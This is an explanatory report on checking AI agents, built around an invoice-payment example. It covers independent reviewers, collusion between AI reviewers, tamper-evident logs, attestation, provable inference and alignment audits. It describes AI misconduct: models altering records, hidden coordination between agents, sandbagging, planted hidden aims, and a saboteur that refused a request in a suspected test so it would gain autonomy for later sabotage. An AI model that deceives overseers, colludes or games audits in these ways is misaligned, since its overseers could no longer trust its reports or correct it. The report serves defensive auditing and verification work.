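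The comparison between rows is more useful than the numbers. Hiring an outside firm to run the same model helps little against most of these faults, while an internal team with separate components does much better. The weakest-link rule partly hides this difference by giving that team only 1 overall, even though its worst modeled result is 52%, compared with 46% for an audit graded 2 on every axis. A company should therefore ask for all three grades.

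### Choosing a second check

The best second check depends on what could mislead the first. Suppose a supplier sends a forged delivery note and the invoice agent accepts it. Any reviewer who reads the same note may accept it too, however different that reviewer is from the agent.

Adding another vendor's model as a second check is easy, but the experiments with AI judges suggest only a modest gain. Even an AI system with a different design may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, whereas about 50% would have if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage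 points over the best single judge.

An ordinary program that compares quantities shares no training with the agent, and no supplier can persuade it with a plausible explanation. But it can still use the same source of data. If both read invoices through software that cuts off long documents, both will miss an extra charge on the last page. The programmer may also have misunderstood the payment rules in the same way as the person who instructed the agent. Even using different code doesn't guarantee that one check will catch what another misses. July's invalid Lean proof got past two checkers because of unrelated bugs.

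A person who repeats the work shares none of the agent's software. Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to four to six independent judges, while nine models were equivalent to about two. The comparison is rough because the human panels were simulated from the same answers that defined what was correct. People also make the same mistakes as each other, as the students did in 1986. The person also has to read the delivery note itself, because a false reason for paying can mislead a clerk who reads only the agent's account.

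Using different data is the best protection against the forged note. The company could compare the invoice with a stock count or the haulier's delivery record. It should first find out where those figures came from, because a stock system that copies its quantities from the supplier's note will contain the same false numbers. Independent records may also arrive too late for a payment that is due this week.

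Withholding the first verdict takes almost no effort and stops the second reviewer from copying it. But the nine AI judges also voted separately, and their errors still coincided. Withholding the verdict also prevents the second reviewer from spotting a flaw in the first one's reasoning. The company can get both benefits by having the second reviewer record a decision before seeing the first.

The company already has a program and separate data for the 8,500 invoices with scanned deliveries. The other 1,500 are harder to check. To save staff time, the company might run another vendor's model on all of them and have staff check a random sample without seeing either verdict.

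The choice of second check matters more when the agent is deceptive. The formulas average over all false reports, but a deceptive agent may learn to produce the kinds that both checks miss. A second check that catches 70% of false reports, including most of those the first one misses, is then more useful than one that catches 90% but has the same gaps as the first.

### How extra reviewers can weaken security

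After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure in three ways. One of them could be working with the attackers and defeat the whole force from inside (a common-mode error). Guards could also take less care because they expect their colleagues to deal with any problem, which Sagan calls social shirking. Finally, managers who feel safer could overcompensate by taking more risks.

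*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) illustrates the shirking argument with numbers. Suppose a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise act independently, two provide 84% protection, three provide 83%, five provide 56% and six provide none.

But the result depends heavily on that assumption. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, protection rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any force of realistic size. Bunn points out that nobody had published data on how strong the effect is. More guards can also allow new safeguards, such as requiring two people to be present for any critical task. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a simulation and found support for two of the three effects. Common-mode error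 made security worse, while shirking mainly wasted effort.

A clerk in an accounts department who knows that an AI reviewer will look at every payment has less reason to open the delivery note and might shirk, while the manager who bought the reviewer assumes that the clerk still checks. The company can reduce this risk by giving each reviewer specific tasks, such as comparing quantities or phoning about bank details, and recording who did each one. It should also measure each reviewer's misses separately, because a joint result makes it hard to tell who has stopped looking.

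Managers could relax other safeguards too far if they multiply the reviewers' individual miss rates to get a combined rate, which is only valid when the reviewers' errors are independent. If they believe that two reviewers together miss 1% of false reports when they really miss 5%, five times as many false reports will get through as they planned for. They might even raise the payment limit because of that mistake.

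New reviewers can also give attackers a way in. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites one database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. An AI reviewer that can read invoices and flag problems adds less risk than one that can also release payments.

### Collusion between AI reviewers

An AI reviewer might help a deceptive agent as well as share its blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which language models preferred text like their own and agents hid coordination inside ordinary-looking output. Copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating, since each could respond to a situation as the other expects.

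The company can make collusion harder by giving the reviewer the original documents instead of the agent's messages, and by keeping the two from sharing memory or other files. It can also limit the reviewer to a few fixed answers. This leaves less room for a hidden message, but staff learn less about why the reviewer objected. The company should also send some of the same invoices to a person or an ordinary program.

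If the AI reviewer repeatedly passes false reports that the other check rejects, the cause could be collusion or a shared blind spot. Either way, the company should stop relying on that reviewer and have someone else recheck the payments it approved.

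## Keeping records that neither the system nor its operator can rewrite

Every check on the invoice agent relies on a record, such as a delivery note or the list of files that the agent opened. Adding reviewers doesn't help if the record they all read has been altered. Some OpenAI models have tried to alter records, and people can have reasons to do it too. For example, a manager who promised savings from the agent may want to change the records of a bad week before the auditors arrive.

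A company can't fully prevent its administrators from changing a file on its own server, but it can keep a tamper-evident log, in which an outsider can detect any later change. This requires some arithmetic and help from someone outside the company.

### Who could falsify each kind of record

The evidence grades of Ghanem and Al-Bander depend on who could falsify a record without anyone noticing.

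| Grade | Kind of record | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account of its work | The agent |
| 1 | Logs kept by the company or its AI provider | The company, the provider or whoever runs the servers |
| 2 | Signed logs whose fingerprint an outside witness holds | A provider that writes a false record in the first place |
| 3 | Records produced under attestation, or with a proof of which model ran | Someone who has broken the secure hardware or the proof system |

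An audit's evidence gets the lowest grade of any record its conclusion depends on. If the finance director's 99% figure comes from the agent's summary, the evidence for it is grade 0, even if attested records support everything else in the audit. The agent's one-line reasons also stay at grade 0 however safely the company stores them, because safe storage shows only that the agent wrote them.

The right grade depends on whom the reader distrusts. Grade 1 is enough for a manager who worries only about the agent, provided the agent cannot write to the log. The simplest way to ensure this is to have the program that carries out the agent's requests keep the log. When the agent asks to open a delivery note, that program records the file and the time, and if the agent never asks, the log has no entry. An outside auditor needs grade 2 because the company may have edited the log.

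### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and almost any change to the file gives a different one.

In a toy version of this, a bookkeeper writes each payment as a number, with the invoice number followed by a four-digit amount, then divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Invoice 3 for $4,900 becomes 34,900, which leaves a remainder of 77. If someone later changes the amount to $490, the number becomes 30,490 and the remainder is 32, so anyone who wrote down 77 will notice.

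The toy hash is easy to cheat, because $4,997 also gives 77. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible results. It is designed so that nobody can find two files with the same hash in a practical amount of time.

Because a hash doesn't show who made a record, the log program also adds a digital signature. It makes the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Suppose the secret key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. Invoice 4, for $2,310, has a hash of 18. To sign it, the program raises 18 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 6. To check the signature, an auditor raises 6 to the third power, which gives 216, and divides by 33. The remainder is 18, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid.

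Anyone can work out this secret key, since 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real keys of this type use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time with ordinary computers.

A signature shows which key signed a record, but not who used it. An administrator with access to the log program's key can rewrite last month's records and sign them again. The company needs a way to prove what the records contained at a given time.

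### A Merkle tree with four invoices

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records into a single one, called the root. Here it is for four payments, with the same toy hash:

| Invoice | Amount | Number to hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,540 | 11540 | 94 |
| 2 | $820 | 20820 | 62 |
| 3 | $4,900 | 34900 | 77 |
| 4 | $2,310 | 42310 | 18 |

The program then writes neighbouring hashes side by side and hashes the combined number. The hashes of invoices 1 and 2 give 9462, which leaves 53. Those of invoices 3 and 4 give 7718, which leaves 55. Combining these two results gives 5355, which leaves 20, the root. Changing invoice 3 to $490 would change its hash to 32, the hash of its pair to 17 and the root to 79.

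Suppose an auditor holds the root, 20, and wants to know whether invoice 3 was in the log. The company hands over the record of invoice 3 and two hashes, 18 and 53. This is an inclusion proof, and the auditor checks it in three steps:

1. Hash the record: 34900 gives 77.
2. Combine it with its neighbour: 7718 gives 55.
3. Combine that with the other pair: 5355 gives 20, which matches the root.

The auditor has seen nothing of the other three invoices except hashes. The proof stays short as the log grows, because each extra hash doubles the number of records it can cover. In a log of 10,000 invoices, a proof needs only 14 hashes.

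The company can also prove that it has only added to the log. When the log held two invoices, its root was 53. The company now supplies the hash 55. The auditor combines 53 with 55, gets the current root, 20, and knows that invoices 1 and 2 are unchanged.

### Giving the root to a witness

All this fails if the company keeps the only copy of the root, since it could rebuild the whole tree from altered records. So it sends each new root to a witness outside its control that records it with the time. The witness could be the company's outside accountants or a public log. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates.

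The company can rewrite any record not yet covered by a root it has sent out. If it publishes a root each night, it can alter that day's payments, about 330 of them, until then. Publishing hourly reduces the number to about 14. The company could also show the auditor one log and the regulator another, so witnesses have to compare the roots they hold. Storing the roots without checking them adds little protection.

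Computing the hashes costs almost nothing. The main expenses are protecting the signing keys and having somebody check the proofs, and grade 2 is still worth the money for most companies. But it only protects records after the log program has written them. If the program's owner has rigged it to record a delivery note as opened when nobody opened it, the log will preserve that false record.

### Remote attestation, from measurement to decision

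Attestation addresses the rigged program. It is cryptographic evidence, signed by hardware, of which program ran and on what machine. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how someone at a distance can check it. In outline:

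1. As the machine starts, the secure chip hashes the software it loads. Engineers call these hashes the measurement.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys inside the protected area. The secret key never leaves.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the new public key, using a secret key that the chip's maker controls and the computer's owner cannot extract. It should also sign a random number from the verifier, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
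4. The verifier checks the signature with the maker's public key. This shows that the statement came from genuine hardware.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with the hash of a program that somebody has inspected. If they differ, the verifier stops here.
6. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts any secret data with the new public key, so that only the measured program can read it.

The fifth step is the easiest to neglect. A hash doesn't show what a program does, so outsiders need the source code and the means to rebuild the program and obtain the same hash. The measurement also has to cover the instructions that the invoice agent's program loads later. Otherwise, the operator can change them and still pass. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to record the configuration in force, because a package can load a reduced set of rules under the same name and version number.

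At grade 3, the signed statement must also include the log program's signing key. Otherwise the operator could run the approved program but sign false records with a different key.

### An audit in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Schnabl and colleagues used attestation to let an auditor test an AI model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. Developers won't share a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, because anyone with a copy could run it, and auditors won't share the test questions because the developer could train the model to pass them. Both sides instead encrypt their secrets and send them to a protected program that each has verified. The program runs the test, releases one overall score, and publishes a signed statement linking that score to the hashes of the model and the test. A customer who later uses the model can get a similar statement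 linking each reply to the model that earned the score.

The prototype ran on Amazon's servers, using a small model compressed to fit in the protected memory. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. It was also about 100 times slower than the GPU. The system can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but the score applies to the compressed model, and the full one may behave differently.

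The protected mode built into newer GPUs removes most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Protection reduced output by about 1–3% with the right settings, but by 30–40% with unadjusted standard software. Training lost 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, and they did not test whether the protection holds. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar pattern on an earlier Nvidia chip, where overhead was high for small inputs and fell as inputs and batches grew.

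Current protected systems are typically unsuitable for frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes of memory, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers.

Attestation requires trusting the hardware maker. A maker that mishandled its keys, or whose government ordered it to sign a false statement, could vouch for a program that never ran. Researchers have also published attacks on several of these technologies, which offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which maker to trust. This makes it harder to pass off a forged result, but it also puts the secrets on every system involved, so breaking any one of them is enough to leak the secrets.

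### Three ways to prove which model produced an output

The invoice company rents its model and set the agent's payment limit after testing a particular version. The provider could save money by quietly serving a smaller or more compressed version. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically inconsistent with the developer's published weights. Some of these differences may have been accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' output for weeks before anyone noticed.

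A provider can use attestation to show which weights its machines loaded. It can also let someone else recompute a sample of its replies, or supply a mathematical proof with each reply.

**Recomputing a sample.** A model often gives different answers when run twice on the same input. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though it always chose the most likely next token.

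One solution is to tolerate small differences and look for large ones. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so the provider and the checker agree on a seed, a starting number that lets them make the same random choices. The checker then feeds the provider's whole reply into a trusted copy of the model and sees which token that copy would have picked at each point. When the provider is honest, over 98% of the tokens match. For each token that doesn't, the checker measures how far its score fell below that of the token the trusted copy preferred, then averages the results over many tokens. With only 300 tokens, this almost perfectly distinguished honest replies from those of a model compressed to four bits per number.

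The provider does no extra work, and checking a reply is several times faster than generating one, because the checker processes all its tokens at once. But the checker needs the model's weights, which the makers of most leading models keep secret. The method is also better at finding a provider that always cuts corners than one that altered a single reply, since the sample may not include that reply. Small changes in settings were harder to detect when honest providers used different types of GPU.

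A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove to a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the operator would prove that a particular set of secret weights produced a particular reply.

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the standard method takes a billion small multiplications. To check the answer, a computer can choose a list of 1,000 random numbers, multiply the second table by the list, and then multiply the first table by the result. If the claimed answer is correct, multiplying it by the same list gives the same numbers. The check takes about three million multiplications, and a wrong answer will almost certainly fail it if the random numbers come from a large enough range.

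Proof systems extend this idea to a whole model. The provider first commits to its weights and intermediate results by hashing them. The hashes determine the random numbers used in the checks, so the provider can't choose those values to suit the checks. It also masks what it reveals with other random numbers to keep the weights secret.

Until recently this was far too slow to use. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited estimates of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. A year later, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that works on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick and is described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one GPU handles about 110 tokens a second. Each 1,024-token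 request comes with a proof of about 19 megabytes, which takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), whereas FlashProve needs about nine seconds.

Making the proof still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a competing system that takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, though its models are smaller. It costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

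| | Secure hardware | Recomputing a sample | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | About 1–3% if well configured | A second run of each sampled reply | About 40 to 95 times the cost of running the model |
| What the checker needs | The expected measurement and the maker's public key | The weights, the seed and a trusted machine | The provider's commitment and the proof |
| What the checker has to trust | The hardware maker, and the building's security | The trusted copy of the model | The mathematics and the checking program |
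| Main gap | Attackers with physical access | A rare altered reply outside the sample | Proofs that cover less than the whole reply |

### What a proof leaves out

The last entry in the table comes from Solberg's comparison of the two systems. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one most likely to follow the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Neither setting checks the random choices. A reply also passes if someone has cut it short. If the invoice agent writes "Pay invoice 412 once the warehouse confirms the count" and someone removes everything after "412", "Pay invoice 412" would still pass.

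Solberg has an interest in pointing this out, since Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where it stops. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 would give away a secret model, so they suit models whose weights are already public.

Both systems' proofs also apply to a modified model. The proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic, so the provider has to convert the model and serve the converted version. Sable's version of one model has the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. On two standard tests, the accuracy of Sable's versions of newer models was within 1.7 percentage points of the originals'. A company that tested the original should test the converted version before relying on it.

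A proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it, and it can also be a valid proof of the wrong statement. Anthropic wrote machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's main security properties in Lean, work it calls "intermediate progress". Pogorelec reports that the company won't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

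Cost is no longer the main obstacle to using proofs at the invoice company. If each invoice fitted into one request at Sable's price, proofs for all 10,000 would cost $640 a month. At $32 an hour, the same money would pay for 20 hours of staff time, enough to inspect 240 invoices. The inspections would be more useful, because the proofs would only show which model approved each payment, and the right model can still report that it checked a delivery note it never opened.

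Attestation has the same limit, because it shows what ran but not whether the output was true or the model's aims were good. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of integrity, including accurate inputs, correct processing, and safe storage. Tamper-evident logs protect storage. In 1999, NASA lost a $328 million Mars orbiter because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds. Signed and witnessed logs would have shown that nobody had altered the figures, but not that the programs used different units.

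### Complete records and partial ones

A sound record can also mislead if it covers only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a firm that graded its own records of 3,413 public web addresses. Its software stopped reading each page at 8,388,608 bytes. The firm had to exclude 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of the page, and 74 of those readings were exactly that length. The hash of a cut-off page is correct. But even if the firm had signed it, sent it to a witness and produced it under attestation, earning grade 3, it would have been evidence only about the beginning of the page.

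Checking a file's length can miss changes that checking its hash would catch. Of the 298 pages that changed between readings, 294 kept the same length.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each important record state its scope: whether the reading finished, which population the record came from, and what was excluded and why. They keep scope separate from the grade because better cryptography can't fill a gap in coverage. A record with no stated scope supports conclusions only about the part that was observed.

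The invoice agent might report in its monthly log that it received 10,000 invoices, read 9,940 to the end, stopped partway through 48 long ones, and skipped 12 damaged files. An auditor who saw only "no mismatches found" would assume that the agent had read them all. These figures could also be false, so the auditor should compare them with a count from another source. If the bank statement lists 15 more payments than the 10,000 invoices in the log, someone paid 15 invoices that were never logged. An inclusion proof would not reveal this, because it only shows that a record is present.

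### Privacy and trade secrets

The details that make a log useful to investigators can also make it useful to thieves. The invoice agent's log contains suppliers' prices, bank details and the names of staff who signed for deliveries. The witness doesn't need any of this, because it receives only roots. An auditor who wants to examine 200 invoices can receive only those 200, with their inclusion proofs.

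Hashes can leak information when there are few possible originals. If a competitor knows that a hash covers a particular invoice number and an amount under $10,000, a computer can find the amount almost instantly by trying every value to the cent. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and keeping the number private.

Permanent records can also conflict with privacy law, which may require the company to delete a former employee's details. The company should therefore keep the documents outside the tree and store only their hashes in it. It can then delete a document and its random number without changing the root, although an auditor can no longer check what the document contained. Lawyers may still argue about whether the remaining hash counts as personal data.

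Developers have more to lose because their weights are the product, so recomputation is hard for them to accept unless the checker works on their premises or on protected hardware. Recomputation also requires storing customers' prompts and replies so that someone can rerun them later. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs avoid handing over the weights, but secure hardware requires trusting its manufacturer, and zero-knowledge proofs require paying to generate them.

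### Verifying agreements between states

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would face the same problems, but the operator would be more powerful and secretive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, says inspectors have to confirm both that a state's declared computing follows the rules and that the state has no undeclared computing. Attestation, recomputation and proofs help with the first task, but they can't reveal an undeclared data centre, which is the gap between integrity and coverage on a national scale.

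Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre uses
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Power measurements can help check the logs. If a data centre declares enough work to account for 60% of its electricity, inspectors can ask what used the rest. These readings are coarse, but FAR.AI points out that this can be an advantage when a state worries about exposing its trade secrets. FAR.AI also doubts that attestation from inside an adversary's own data centre would be enough alone, since a government has time, money and physical access to the chips.

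Baker and colleagues predict that each layer, once fully built, could verify compliance on its own, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research advances. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested. FlashProve and Sable have since made part of the needed research look more achievable, but only for running moderately sized models, not for training them.

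The layers that depend on people are closer to being ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that whistleblowers and interviews can cover loosely worded promises, such as a commitment to take safety seriously, while technical methods can often check only narrow claims about a model. An employee might also know about the undeclared data centre. Whether inspectors hear about it depends on how many people know and what the state would do to someone who talked.

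## Auditing a model for hidden aims and concealed behaviour

Even reliable records of every invoice an agent has handled can't show how it would treat an invoice unlike any it has seen. Suppose the invoice agent's model has learned to favour a particular group of companies, none of which is a supplier yet. Staff could inspect all 10,000 payments a month and find nothing wrong, because the favouritism wouldn't appear until one of those companies sent its first invoice.

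An alignment audit is a search for hidden aims or concealed behaviour in a model. Here, a model has a hidden aim if it tends to bring about some outcome but doesn't reveal this tendency when asked. Auditors put the model in situations that haven't come up in its normal work, and look for clues in its training data and internal activity.

### The stages of an audit

Auditors begin with hypotheses because nobody can test every situation. They draw some of these from past incidents and some from what the training rewarded. For the invoice agent, one hypothesis might be that it approves doubtful invoices more readily when the backlog is long.

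The auditors' access determines which hypotheses they can test, and how:

| Access | What auditors can do with it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Invent situations and compare the model's replies | Any customer |
| The raw text the model receives | Write the start of its reply, or have it continue a document or the user's side of a conversation | The developer, and some customers |
| Training data | Search for material that could have taught the behaviour | The developer |
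| Weights | Read or alter internal activity, or train the model further | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |

Behavioural probes need the least access. Auditors invent a situation, let the model act in it and read what it did. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates much of this. Auditors write seed instructions, such as "see whether the agent hides a mistake from its manager", and Petri turns each one into a simulated environment with its own tools. It then runs the model there, adjusts to unexpected actions and picks out the most interesting transcripts. The invoice company could run a simpler probe by submitting the same faulty invoice under 50 supplier names and seeing whether any name gets it approved.

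If one does, the developer can search the training data for documents that might explain it. Auditors with the weights can also examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text.

Finally, the auditors write a report. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 bases its case on three claims, about what to expect given earlier models and the training, what the alignment assessment found, and whether the model could have undermined that assessment. Reports often neglect the third, although good behaviour in an audit means little if the model could manipulate the result. A useful report also lists the hypotheses the auditors tested and the access they had, so that readers can see what the audit did not cover.

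### Auditing games

When an audit of an ordinary model finds no hidden aim, auditors can't tell whether that result is correct, because nobody knows whether the model has one. Researchers address this with an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden aim and other teams try to discover it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Their model had learned to exploit supposed quirks in the scoring programs used for training, even when this made its answers worse for the user, and to conceal this. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the aim, while a fourth that could only chat with the model did not. Four teams are too few to show that access made the difference, because the fourth may have been less lucky or less skilled.

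People can play an auditing game only once because they then know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure their success rate. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that played the same game using chat, data search and tools for reading the model's internal activity. In one run, the internal readings suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model.

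A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Success depended on reading the model's internals and searching the training data, which supports giving auditors more than chat access. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

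Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to recognise them. A commenter on the post objected that the agents missed some of the more dangerous behaviours, including deliberately poor research.

### Success rates on 56 models

Testing on one planted aim is a narrow basis for judging an auditing method. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. Further training, in a milder or a stricter form, then taught them all not to confess.

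An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri's standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
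| Openings for the model's replies, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The user's side of conversations, continued from a helper model's prompts | 53.2% |
| Documents for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |

Without the helper model, the agent had to think up its own documents for the audited model to continue. It then didn't use the technique at all in two-thirds of runs, and it did no better than with chat alone. The honesty tool made the agent's results worse because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

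The agent's success also depended on how the models had been trained. Averaged across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stricter training. Nobody knows which group is more like a real model with a hidden aim.

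One planted behaviour closely resembles favouritism towards a supplier. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting. When it had the model write the user's side of conversations, the imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. In the two groups with milder training, it identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs for one group and 14 of 16 for the other. Auditors of the invoice agent could have it write sample invoices and check whether one company's name keeps appearing.

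AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has something to find. It also allows ten guesses, which makes success easier than it would be for an auditor who has to name one problem and defend the conclusion.

### The UK game with models that underperform

One form of concealed behaviour is doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that hid a dangerous ability during tests might go into use with too few safeguards. The invoice company has a smaller version of this problem. It accepts "could not verify" as a proper answer, so an agent could give that answer for hard invoices it was able to match.

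*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by AISI with two research partners. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless their input contained a secret trigger. Their performance with the trigger proved that they had the ability. The other three were honest but had features that might look suspicious, such as switching between languages.

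A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly, whereas coin tosses would get two or three right on average. It suspected all three honest models, and the only model it considered fit for use was in fact underperforming. Reading transcripts misled the team most, because it took odd habits as signs of guilt and mistook the underperforming model's errors for those of a weaker model.

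The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on just one correct example of a test restored full performance in both underperforming models, although the team ran out of time to try this on every test. It finished with two of five correct. Some honest models also improved after the training, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

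Training was therefore better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it for removal for now, which doesn't require them to determine whether the model was hiding anything. The invoice company could ask its developer to train the model on a few correctly matched invoices.

### Finding saboteurs that don't hide

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the kind of audit that Anthropic performs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. None was trained to evade an audit. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 seed instructions for the audit. A researcher had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

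The automated part alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged the bad behaviour in individual transcripts, but the behaviour no longer showed once the scores were averaged and the findings summarised. If ten of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 1, the average is still only about 1.04. People should therefore read the worst transcripts even when the summary is reassuring.

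This is good evidence that such an audit would catch a model that made no effort to hide. The two harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, which made the game harder than a real audit in one respect. But the saboteurs also caused damage outside Anthropic's work, which gave the researcher more chances to catch them.

### Models that recognise a test

In one transcript from that game, a saboteur received an unauthorised request to deploy another AI model. In its notes, it considered whether the request was a test, in which case refusing could "build trust and give me more autonomy later for actual sabotage", and then it refused. An auditor who looked only at the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

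A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for this during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, using two language models. The first, the verbalizer, describes an activation in a few English sentences. The second, the reconstructor, is given only those sentences and is trained to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the sentences have to carry information about the activation.

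The sentences sometimes indicated that Claude believed it was being tested, even though its output didn't mention a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that this happened in 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finding in other ways. For instance, when they edited the prompts to be more realistic, the signs of test recognition changed as expected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the signs would change in the same way if the model were merely registering that a prompt was artificial or formatted like a benchmark. The objection is fair, but auditors still have reason to worry, because a model that registers the difference could also act on it.

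One response is to make tests more realistic, as Anthropic has tried to do in the second version of Petri. The invoice company could audit its agent with real invoices from past months, which look like ordinary work. But past invoices alone can't show how the agent behaves in unfamiliar situations, which is the purpose of the audit. The company can change a few details in each invoice, such as the supplier or the amount, to move gradually away from familiar cases. It should also compare the audit's results with those of its random inspections. If the agent makes fewer false reports in the audit than on similar invoices at work, it may be recognising the audit.

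### How far to trust readings of internal activity

Internal readings are attractive because a model's activations could reveal what its output doesn't, even if it behaves perfectly throughout a test. The simplest tool is a probe, a formula trained on examples of, say, honest and deceptive text to score each activation. In the AISI game, probes correctly indicated deception in one of the underperforming models on many tests. But they also raised false alarms over a harmless habit of using double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

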